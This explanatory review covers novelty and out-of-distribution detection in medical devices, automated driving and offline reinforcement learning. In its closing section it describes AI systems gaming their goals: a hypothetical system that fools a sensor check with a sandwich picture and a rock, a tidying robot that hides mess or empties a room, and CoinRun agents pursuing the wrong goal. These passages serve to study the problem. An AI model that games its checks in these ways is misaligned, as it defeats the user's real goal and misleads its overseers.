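In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that use AI. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what makers should submit. Its recommendations include:

- a list of compatible input devices and scanning protocols;
- a description of any quality-control criteria or algorithms for the input data, including AI-based ones;
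- tests of how well the model copes with foreseeable changes in its inputs;
- test data from sites other than those that supplied the development data, with at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example;
- separate results for subgroups, including different types of scanner.

The second item covers learned detectors, but asks manufacturers to describe a check only if they have one. For new scanners, the rest relies mainly on manufacturers testing the model on them beforehand. None of this is binding. The document was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a priority for the following 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

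In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, FDA scientists Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) combine feature-based scores with control charts, a factory quality-control tool that raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its normal range. Their framework covers both single unusual images and gradual drift in the data, which can affect a device without its users noticing.

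It is hard to tell how many authorised products check their inputs with a learned detector, because the public summaries of cleared devices often give few details of how the algorithms work.

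## How well does detection work in automated driving?

A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second, so its detector has to work on live video. It also has to locate unfamiliar objects, because the car needs to brake for a sofa in its lane but usually not for one on the pavement.

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of out-of-distribution objects, a kangaroo, which training data from cities would lack, and a familiar vehicle with a large bullbar. Ordinary debris is a more frequent danger. It contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year between 2011 and 2014, according to figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025).

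### Scores for pixels, masks and boxes

A segmentation network assigns a class such as road, car or building to every pixel. The simplest detector computes one minus the MSP at each pixel, which gives a heat map of unfamiliarity. Energy and maximum logit scores can be mapped in the same way. These maps can also highlight the edges of familiar objects, because the network is uncertain there too. In *Beyond Pixel Uncertainty*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) identify these edges as a source of false alarms and add that predictions change from frame to frame, which makes it hard to set a threshold.

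Many newer networks propose a set of masks, each with its own class probabilities. The score for class $k$ at a pixel sums over the masks $q$:

$$P_k = \sum_q C_{q,k}\, M_q$$

Here $M_q$ is how strongly mask $q$ covers the pixel, from 0 to 1, and $C_{q,k}$ is the probability that the mask shows class $k$. Suppose a mask is 98% likely to be road. It covers an ordinary road pixel with strength 0.97, so $P_{\text{road}}$ is 0.95 and the unfamiliarity score is 0.05. The same mask covers a cardboard box in the lane with strength 0.08, so if no other mask covers the box, the score there is 0.92. A softmax over two classes could never give a score above 0.5, because its probabilities must sum to 1. Masks don't have this limit, but a network can still cover the box with its road mask and give it a low score.

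PixOOD compares image patches with the training data. For each class, it fits a Gaussian to two numbers per patch, the logit and the distance to the nearest of 1,000 stored prototypes. It then flags patches that fit no class.

An object detector draws boxes and classifies the contents of each, so any score based on outputs or features can apply to a box. But if the detector draws no box around an unknown object, that object gets no score. DetSeg, Zhu and colleagues' method, therefore looks for objects of every kind first and then discards the familiar ones.

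Location can also make a familiar object dangerous, such as a traffic cone in the middle of a lane. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, moved such objects from the background of training pictures onto the road and trained a network to flag them. Adding these 6,000 pictures to two other sets of artificial anomalies raised the average precision on one benchmark from 92.1% to 94.1%. The network still flagged a carriage and some distant mountains, having seen nothing like them in training.

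### Results on camera benchmarks

Average precision (AP) is essentially the AUPR with anomalous pixels as the class of interest. Driving papers use the version of FPR@95 that measures false alarms, which is the share of normal pixels flagged when the detector catches 95% of the anomalous ones.

The two main benchmarks are Fishyscapes, from 2019, and SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021. Chan, Lis and colleagues, in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, blamed slow progress largely on the lack of solid benchmarks. Their anomaly track has 100 test photographs from the web, and their obstacle track has 382 pictures of objects that people placed on roads. Fishyscapes has a set with real staged obstacles, Lost and Found, and a set with artificially added ones. The table shows AP, with the false-alarm rate in brackets, for LARAD and four other methods in the comparison that Mu and colleagues published in July 2026:

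| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 90.9% (11.6%) | 91.8% (0.5%) | 70.8% (6.3%) |
| UNO | 96.3% (2.0%) | 93.2% (0.2%) | 74.8% (2.7%) |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9% (4.9%) | 95.3% (0.07%) | not given |
| PixOOD | 68.9% (54.3%) | 88.9% (0.3%) | 93.6% (0.5%) |
| LARAD | 96.6% (2.5%) | 90.6% (0.07%) | 77.8% (11.6%) |

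On the artificial Fishyscapes set, LARAD reached 98.0%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. The methods rank differently depending on the test set, as they do for image classifiers. PixOOD, for example, is far ahead on Lost and Found but far behind on the web photographs. Mu and colleagues attribute their weak result on Lost and Found to its very small, isolated obstacles, which a method that relies on layout tends to miss. The anomaly track has only 100 photographs, so the 0.3-point gap between LARAD and UNO is little evidence that one is better than the other.

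Simple scores such as the MSP and the Mahalanobis distance do badly in automated driving. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports F1 scores below 15% for such methods on the anomaly track and below 12% on the obstacle track. Good detection doesn't always require retraining. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a training-free method that reached an AP of 92.8% on the anomaly track.

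These tests usually ignore everything except the road and pavement. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects the scores, using the original Lost and Found pictures, which have labels for the whole frame. A small version of PixOOD had an AP of 87.5% and a false-alarm rate of 1.8% on the road region, but an AP of 0.2% and a false-alarm rate of 70.5% on the full frame. The false alarms came from buildings, sky and vegetation.

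A car with a reliable map of the drivable surface could discard flags outside the road, so the full-frame figure overstates the problem for such a car. But it would then depend on a second system to locate the road, and it would ignore an unknown animal on the verge until the animal stepped onto the road.

Accuracy tables also omit speed. De Martino and colleagues aimed for 25 frames a second, but the original software managed only 4.3 on an embedded computer of the kind a vehicle might carry, or one result every 6.5 metres at 100 km/h. They reached 75 frames a second by moving the scoring to the graphics processor and compiling the network for it, but only with images shrunk to 640 pixels wide. The AP of 87.5% came from images 2,048 pixels wide. They tested several sizes on railway scenes with artificial obstacles, where the AP was 39.5% at 640 pixels and 46.8% at 896 pixels. The system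 still ran at 35 frames a second at the larger of these two sizes.

### Finding objects with lidar

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, so it works in the dark and gives the position of an obstacle directly. The STU benchmark of Nekrasov and colleagues has 70 lidar sequences with unexpected objects. In 68 of them, people placed the objects on the road, and only two show debris the researchers came across while driving. A scan has about 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to the anomaly.

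Detection worked poorly in the first tests. The maximum logit, applied to each point, had an average precision (AP) of 1.0%, and an ensemble of three networks had 5.2%. In one scene, the network confidently labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle.

Training on artificial anomalies has improved detection in LiDAR scans. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) raised random patches of road surface in ordinary scans and trained the network to flag them. Average precision on the STU validation set was 67.1% when these patches were the only outliers in training, compared with 2.1% when the only outliers were the unlabelled objects already in the training data. The full method reached 74.2%. The patches probably help so much because the test objects also stick up from the road. It is reasonable to exploit this resemblance in driving,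 but it may not help the network detect a hole or a hanging cable.

The best validation result is in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, November 2026). One half of the system is a segmentation network trained on artificial anomalies. The other half learns to reconstruct the features of normal scenes and applies a Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction errors. At the same false-alarm rate, the reconstruction half found at least one point of 37% of the objects that the segmentation half missed, while the segmentation half did so for 14% of the objects that the reconstruction half missed. Together they reached an AP of 90.0% and a false-alarm rate of 0.08%.

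That AP is calculated over points, most of which belong to large nearby objects. The system found 66% of objects, counting an object as found if its predicted and true outlines overlapped by more than half. Results may also be lower on the hidden test set. The AP of the method by Li, Xiang and colleagues fell from 74.2% on the validation set to 61.3% on the hidden one, and the share of objects it found fell from 50% to 26%.

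The STU scores also only cover distances up to 50 metres. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 55 metres from 100 km/h, not counting reaction time. A perfect score would therefore show that the detection range is sufficient for city driving but not for motorway driving.

Cameras can add colour and texture to the lidar points. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) lets each small area of the lidar map use features from eight cameras, and runs at 21.8 frames a second. It raised the AP of an older lidar method from 27.5% to 35.7%, but a control without images reached 33.0%, so the images contributed less than three percentage points. The lidar-only system of Jiang and colleagues did far better on the same validation sequences.

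Zhang, Wang and Zuo's system has an AUROC of 97.2%, but anomalies are so rare that most of its flags are wrong. At the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous points, it flags about 83,000 of them along with 20.55 million normal ones, so one flag in 250 is correct. With Jiang and colleagues' false-alarm rate of 0.08%, about one flag in three would be correct.

### What an hour of driving adds up to

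A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 90,000 frames an hour. If a detector raises a false alarm in one frame out of a thousand, the car gets 90 false alarms an hour. To get down to one an hour, the detector could raise a false alarm in only about one frame out of 90,000.

Vehicles therefore track objects over time and can wait until several frames agree. The benefit depends on whether the errors in neighbouring frames are independent. Suppose the car reacts only after three flagged frames in a row. If the errors are independent, a rate of 1% per frame becomes $0.01^3$, or about one frame in a million. But a detector that mistakes a wet patch for an object will probably do so again 40 milliseconds later. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, false alarms come in runs of ten frames on average, and 81% of the runs last for three frames or more:

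| Frames with a false alarm | Flagged frames per hour | Alarms per hour after three frames, independent errors | Alarms per hour after three frames, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 0.09 | 73 |
| 0.1% | 90 | under 0.0001 | 7.3 |
| 0.01% | 9 | under 0.0001 | 0.7 |

Lidar measurements suggest that many errors persist from one scan to the next. When Jiang and colleagues averaged the scores from the reconstruction half of their detector over up to four earlier scans, that half's false-alarm rate at 95% recall fell from 1.9% to 0.85%. This is a useful gain, but it should have been much larger if the errors were independent. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) also reports that using neighbouring frames makes camera-based segmentation more accurate and consistent.

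Their complete system still produced 331 false objects in 1,960 scans. At ten scans a second, that is about 1.7 a second, or 6,100 an hour. This overstates how often a car would brake wrongly, since one kerb can count in many successive scans and a real object with a badly drawn outline also counts as false. Even so, the rate is far too high for a car to brake for every object the system flags.

Waiting for two more frames at 25 frames a second also delays detection by 80 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 2.2 metres. The delay grows if the detector misses the object in one of the frames and the count starts again.

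### Crashes, recalls and standards

The best-documented case of a misclassified road user is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other". With each switch the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed its response for one second, which Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms.

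Flagging an unfamiliar object might not have saved her, since the sensors had detected her in time. The system failed in how it handled an object it couldn't classify. A tracker that keeps an object's history regardless of its label would have addressed that directly.

Operators have also reported encounters with familiar objects in unusual positions. In December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because of how it was being towed, and recalled the software. Trucks are a known class, so a detector designed to flag new classes could reasonably have accepted this one.

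Detecting an unfamiliar object is a different problem from detecting that a car has left its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and light for which the manufacturer designed the system. A car can meet a sofa on a dry motorway at noon, well inside the domain, and snow can put it outside the domain even when every object in view is familiar. In a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a lorry crossed the path of a Tesla on Autopilot. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise that kind of crossing traffic, yet drivers could switch it on where such traffic occurred. A car can check many of the domain's limits with maps, clocks and rain sensors, without a novelty score.

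ISO 21448, a standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system cannot cope with a situation. Manufacturers that follow it search for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce both known and unknown hazardous situations, and keep monitoring vehicles in the field. They set their own acceptance criteria, so the standard doesn't prescribe a detector for unfamiliar inputs or a maximum number of false alarms per hour. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.

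None of these investigations and recalls shows how many unknown objects a fleet met, how many its software flagged, or how often it braked unnecessarily. The benchmarks can't provide these figures either, because nearly all of their anomalies are staged, pasted in or taken from the web. Nekrasov and colleagues note that TOR4D and Rare4D, the lidar collections with naturally occurring road anomalies, are proprietary. Reporting the false-alarm rate per hour on ordinary roads and the share of real hazards caught at the same threshold would be more useful than raising AP by another point.

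## Why do learned value estimates fail on actions missing from the data?

For a system that learns to act, the unfamiliar input is often an action that nobody took in the recorded situation. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Because trial and error can be slow, expensive or dangerous, for example when the agent drives a car or chooses a patient's treatment, offline reinforcement learning uses only a fixed log of past behaviour. The log records what happened after the actions that people or earlier programs took, but not what would have happened after other actions. An agent could avoid this gap by only copying the logged behaviour, but the aim is usually to do better than that behaviour.

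### How one wrong estimate spreads

Many methods learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies rewards once for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Each record in the log holds a state $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Q-learning, the standard method, moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

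$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The maximum covers every action available in the next state, including actions missing from the log. The network outputs a value for those too, just as the cat-and-dog classifier labels an aeroplane.

Suppose the logged action in the next state is worth 1, and an unlogged action is worth 0 but has an estimate of 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no immediate reward, the target is 2.7, when it should be 0.9. Later updates pass the error back to earlier states:

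| Steps before the wrong estimate | Learned value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 0.73 |

All three values in the table are three times too high, even though every action in the table is in the log. The policy also takes the unlogged action at the end of the route and earns 0 instead of 1. If the earliest state also offers a logged action worth 2, the policy instead chooses a route that has an estimated value of 2.19 but earns nothing.

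Choosing the action with the highest estimated value can produce overestimation even when the errors aren't biased upwards. Suppose ten unlogged actions are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates average 0, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, and the highest of 100 averages 2.51. Maximising selects the action with the largest overestimate, and the same can happen when a policy maximises a learned reward.

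An agent that can still run trials usually corrects such mistakes. It tries the overrated action, receives 0, and the next update lowers the estimate. The overestimate can be useful, because it makes the agent explore. During offline training, the agent cannot try the action, so the data never include the reward of 0 that would lower the estimate of 3.

### Experiments that isolated the problem

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this failure "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Missing data is the main cause, but they list two others. The log may contain too few records to estimate how often each chance outcome occurs, and training gives most weight to actions that are common in the log, which the new policy may not prefer.

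They tested the idea on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a widely used algorithm called DDPG. In each test, one agent produced the data by acting, and a second agent learned from that data without acting:

- In the "final buffer" test, the second agent learned from all one million steps of the first agent's training, with a lot of random noise in the actions to give broad coverage.
- In the "concurrent" test, both agents learned at the same time from the same records, but only the first one acted.
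- In the "imitation" test, the second agent learned from one million steps by an already trained expert.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three tests, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The concurrent test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The agent that acted could try the actions it overestimated, and its values stayed stable, while the agent that only watched did worse in every trial. In the imitation test, the second agent learned only from expert behaviour and soon preferred actions that the expert never took.

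### Staying near logged actions

If the agent considers only logged actions, its value estimates in the example above are correct, at 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in an environment without chance outcomes, a policy that keeps to logged actions in logged states has no extrapolation error. The best such policy also does at least as well as the logged behaviour from any state in the log.

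Real actions are often continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, so the exact same action rarely occurs twice. Their practical method, BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), therefore uses a generative model as its measure of novelty. An action counts as familiar if the model, trained on the log, is likely to produce it in that state:

1. Sample several candidate actions from the generative model.
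2. Let a second network adjust each one within a small range.
3. Take the candidate with the highest estimated value.

BCQ imitates the logged behavior when it uses one candidate action with no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when it uses very many candidates and a wide range of adjustment. On the three tests above and a fourth with noisy demonstrations, it was the only method that always matched or beat the agent that had produced the data. Its value estimates were stable on data that had made DDPG's diverge, which supports the view that actions missing from the data had caused the divergence.

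### Lowering the values of unlogged actions

BCQ depends on how well its generative model describes the log, which is hard when many different people or programs contributed to it. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, needs no such model. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{log}}\,[Q(s,a)]\Big]$$

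The first part of the penalty has the same formula as the energy score, with actions in place of classes, and the largest values dominate it. Minimising the penalty lowers the values that are currently high and raises those of logged actions. In the example, the estimates are 1 for the logged action and 3 for the unlogged one. The penalty's slopes with respect to them are −0.88 and +0.88, so a training step raises the first estimate and lowers the second. The ordinary loss holds the logged value near its target, but the data supply no target for the unlogged action, so nothing stops its value from falling.

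CQL measures novelty implicitly. In the theory, its penalty on an action grows with $\pi(a|s)/\pi_\beta(a|s) - 1$, where $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of taking the action and $\pi_\beta$ is the action's frequency in the log. If the policy takes an action 80% of the time and the log contains it 10% of the time, this expression equals 8 − 1 = 7. Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the policy is at most its true value. The proof assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the log, and they did not fully extend it to deep networks.

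Their measurements on Hopper agree with the theory. The table gives the predicted value of the learned policy minus its actual value, for CQL and for methods that take the minimum of several value networks:

| Source of the log | CQL | Minimum of 2 networks | Minimum of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mediocre policy | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |
| Several policies mixed | −11 | 15 million | 2,500 |
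| A mediocre and an expert policy | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,000 |

### Penalising disagreement

Ensemble methods train several value networks and measure an action's novelty by how much their estimates disagree. Training pushes the networks to agree on logged actions but not on others. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) showed that taking the minimum of $N$ networks' estimates is roughly the same as subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from their mean. The multiple is about 0.6 for two networks, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500.

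Suppose the estimates for an unlogged action average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and those for a logged action average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With two networks, the penalised values are about 1.8 and 0.94, so the policy still chooses the unlogged action. With ten networks, they are about −0.1 and 0.84, so the policy chooses the logged action.

An and colleagues beat CQL on many datasets just by adding networks, but they needed 500 for the log from one mediocre Hopper policy, the same dataset on which the minimum of two networks was trillions too high. They found that the networks' values often sloped the same way around a logged action. If every network assigns a slightly higher value to a slightly larger force, their estimates for that force are close together even though none of them has data on it. The estimates then differ too little to reveal actions just outside the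 log, which resembles the near-OOD problem in image classification. Adding a loss term that makes the slopes differ cut the number of networks needed to about a tenth.

### When caution costs too much

All three remedies make the agent pessimistic about what the log doesn't show. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that, in theory, a pessimistic method can perform about as well as any policy that the log covers well, even if the log covers other policies badly. But if the log covers only poor policies, the method is only guaranteed to do about as well as those. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the agent then avoids poorly covered actions even when their true value is high.

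*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses two slot machines to illustrate a drawback of penalizing uncertainty. The log contains only the first machine, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent plays that machine forever. The paper's alternative agent has no penalty and trains on many plausible versions of the second machine. It learns to try the second machine briefly before settling on the better machine.

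If the second machine pays 90% of the time, an agent that spends ten of its 100 plays testing it and then stays with it wins about 90 times, against 50 for the cautious agent. If it pays 10% of the time, the ten test plays produce about four fewer wins. Exploring is the better choice here because a bad play does so little harm. A bad dose of a drug could do far more, and this agent explores after deployment.

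Across 33 standard datasets, the method's advantage depended on the dataset. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of low-quality behaviour and on 5 of 7 with mediocre behaviour and moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage. Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to their own method. Over 12 simulated walking and running datasets, the average score was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with a mild one and 57.4 with the strongest. But on the dataset from one mediocre Hopper policy, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106.

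No single level of caution suits every log, and the right level is hard to choose offline. Ni and colleagues, like the researchers they compare themselves with, tuned their settings by running the finished policies in the true environment. Tuning early image detectors on the test outliers gave the same advantage, which someone with only a log doesn't have.

Ni and colleagues' method still needs a novelty score, which it uses to decide when to end a practice run. The agent practises inside 100 learned models of the environment, and a run ends when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere on the logged data. Long runs reduce overestimation because the discount shrinks any error in the value estimate at the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 2 adds 1.98 to the target after one step and 0.15 after 256. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold so that runs ended sooner,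 scores fell almost to zero on 16 datasets.

The pattern of the penalty on value estimates can matter more than its size. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) proved in *Generalization in offline RL* that a very pessimistic value function that respects the task's symmetries can generalise better than a mildly pessimistic one. For example, a robot arm that reaches equally well in every direction needs the same values for all directions, but data that covers only some of them produces an uneven penalty.

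### What limits offline learning now

Extrapolation error is no longer the only obstacle. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested four standard methods on four hard simulated robotics tasks where this error should hardly matter. They generated logs of up to one billion steps, 1,000 times the usual size, and removed test goals that might need generalisation beyond the data. No method solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest, which involves stacking and moving many cubes. Much larger networks did not solve it either.

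Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks. Each update copies errors from the next state's estimate and can add a new one. If every update adds an error of 0.1 and there is no discount, the errors add up to about 410 over 4,096 steps. If each update instead sums the actual rewards of 64 steps before using an estimate, there are only 64 updates and the total error is 6.4. In a test comparing the two methods, the one-step version got worse much faster than the 64-step version as the task grew from 256 to 4,096 steps. Shortening the chain of updates also improved results on the robotics tasks.

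However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data.

### Detecting change while the agent acts

A cautious policy can still fail after deployment if a sensor breaks or an engine weakens. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine such faults in LunarLander, a simulation in which a trained agent lands a spacecraft. Each fault began with 334 steps left in a 500-step flight.

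Comparing scores from before and after the fault would be misleading, because many scores drift upwards during a normal flight. Mittag and colleagues instead compared each score with one from the same moment of a matching flight without the fault. One detector's average AUROC fell from 90% to 54% as a result. The table gives the detector with the best AUROC for each fault, and how long it took to raise an alarm:

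| Fault | Best AUROC | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 99.9% | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings dropping to zero | 99.8% | 0.9 |
| Sensor readings shuffled in time | 99.9% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 99.7% | 0 |
| Engine command sticks | 91.9% | 45 |
| All movements scaled up | 92.7% | 297 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | 86.9% | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | 69.7% | 323 |
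| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | 63.6% | 334 |

Late readings are hard to detect because each one is a normal reading from up to ten steps earlier. The researchers added this fault to the recordings after the flight, so the agent never steered by the late readings. A real delay would disturb the flight, which might make it easier to detect.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a warning in time to act. For the last four faults in the table, the best detector was a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action and uses the prediction error as its score. When all movements changed, it ranked faulty moments well but raised the alarm about 300 steps late. Its threshold was the highest score on spare normal data, which kept false alarms low but delayed the alarm. On the same fault, a detector based on simple statistics of recent readings had an AUROC of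 89.9% and raised the alarm after 27 steps.

These results come from one environment and one trained agent. In November 2026 the same team tested 15 detectors on six environments with ten agents each, in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). Their new detector compares how well a forward model predicts the next state with how well a backward model recovers the previous one. Its AUROC averaged 95.8%, against 91.7% for the prediction-error model, over the only four faults they could test fairly in every environment: noise, dropped readings, sudden shifts and stuck commands. On late readings, the new detector reached only about 68%. The forward model alone did about as well overall and detected faults slightly sooner, so they recommend the simpler version.

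Simple detectors do well elsewhere too. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only an average over the episode and a measure of similarity to the training data. It reports accuracy about five points higher than strong earlier detectors, with roughly 600 times less computation.

The November tests set nearly every threshold to flag 5% of normal steps, or about 25 false flags in 500 steps. The new detector averages scores over 20 steps, which bunches many of these flags together. Even so, an agent that handed control to a backup system at the first flag would probably abandon many normal episodes.

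## Could a novelty score mark the boundary of a learned goal?

Offline agents stay near logged actions because extrapolation error makes their value estimates unreliable elsewhere. Similarly, a system that has learned its goal from examples may misjudge outcomes unlike those examples. Taylor et al. (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and must then make screwdrivers. The simplest rule that separates the two sets may also admit an extremely tiny screwdriver, which is cheaper to make. The narrowest rule admits only the 10,000 example screwdrivers, and since the system can't copy any of them exactly, it could make nothing. Taylor et al. want a "conservative" concept between these extremes and suggest anomaly detection as one possible aid. They leave open what counts as a reasonable conservative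 concept.

In its simplest form, the proposal applies two checks to the outcome a plan would produce. The goal concept, the system's learned test of which outcomes achieve its goal, must accept the outcome, and a novelty score must place it close to the examples the concept was learned from. If either check fails, the system does nothing or asks a person.

The novelty score measures whether an outcome resembles the examples, not whether it achieves the user's goal. Resemblance and success usually go together for ordinary outcomes, but they may not for others.

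### Four rooms

Suppose a household robot learns to tidy from photographs that people have labelled tidy or untidy. For each plan, it predicts a photograph of the finished room. A classifier judges whether the predicted photograph shows a tidy room, and a novelty detector fitted to the tidy examples accepts or flags the photograph.

| Finished room | Resembles the examples? | Meets the goal? | Novelty detector |
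|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tidy room | Yes | Yes | Accepts, correctly |
| Tidy room with unfamiliar furniture | No | Yes | Flags, needlessly |
| Room after the robot threw the furniture out of the window | No | No | Flags, correctly |
| Room with the mess hidden in a cupboard | Yes | No | Accepts, wrongly |

The detector is most useful for the emptied room, which a classifier that has learned to look for a clear floor could rate tidier than any room in the examples. But the detector catches it only if its features reflect the missing furniture, and a bare room resembles the blank images that some detectors accept as in-distribution.

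Changing the threshold doesn't reliably prevent errors on a room with unfamiliar furniture. Suppose the ordinary room has a familiarity score of 0.9, a room with a new sofa 0.5 and the emptied room 0.3. A threshold of 0.4 correctly separates the emptied room from the other two. But a bright orange sofa may change a photograph more than a missing bookcase. If the room with the sofa scored 0.3 and the emptied room 0.5, every threshold would get at least one of them wrong.

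The room with the hidden mess scores 0.9, the same as the ordinary room, because their photographs are identical. No score computed from the photograph alone can separate them. A conformal guarantee doesn't help either, because it limits false alarms on ordinary tidy rooms, not missed messes.

Taylor et al. treat this as a separate problem, with the example of a system that should put a sandwich in a room. It could instead put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. They suggest comparing states of the world instead of sensor readings:

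$$U(S) = -\lVert \phi(S) - \phi(G) \rVert^2$$

Here $S$ is the state that the system's world model predicts, $G$ is a state in which the room certainly contains a sandwich, and $\phi$ is a short list of features. The designers choose $\phi$ to predict what the system would observe after later actions. Moving the camera would expose the printed picture, so the picture and the sandwich should have different features. Opening the cupboard would likewise expose the mess. $U$ still measures resemblance to an example, but it accounts for what the system could find out as well as what one photograph shows. This requires a world model that correctly represents what is behind the cupboard door. Taylor et al. proposed the idea but did not test it.

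### When the examples fit more than one goal

A learned goal can also be wrong because the examples fit several goals equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, so reaching the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

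In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. One formal definition compares two probabilities of the agent's path $\tau$. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is the path's average probability for agents pursuing various reward functions. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is its average probability under policies that need not pursue any goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

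A novelty detector ought to flag a moved coin, because the training levels don't determine what the agent should do about it. There is a similar ambiguity in another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 tests, it went for the gem 89% of the time. That was a mistake only if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow things. Both objects were new, so a detector would have been right to stop the agent and request instructions.

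However, an unfamiliar situation doesn't always lead to failure. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing moved coins. A later paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar coin position would interrupt that agent needlessly.

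Conversely, the goal can fail on inputs that look almost the same as the training data. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earns rewards by opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Only the proportions of familiar objects had changed, which a detector that scores single frames could easily miss.

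### Agents that ask for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a detector can help the CoinRun agent. They trained one agent on the ordinary levels and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. The ordinary agent then played 1,000 levels in which the coin had been moved. Whenever the detector fired, the expert chose the ordinary agent's next action.

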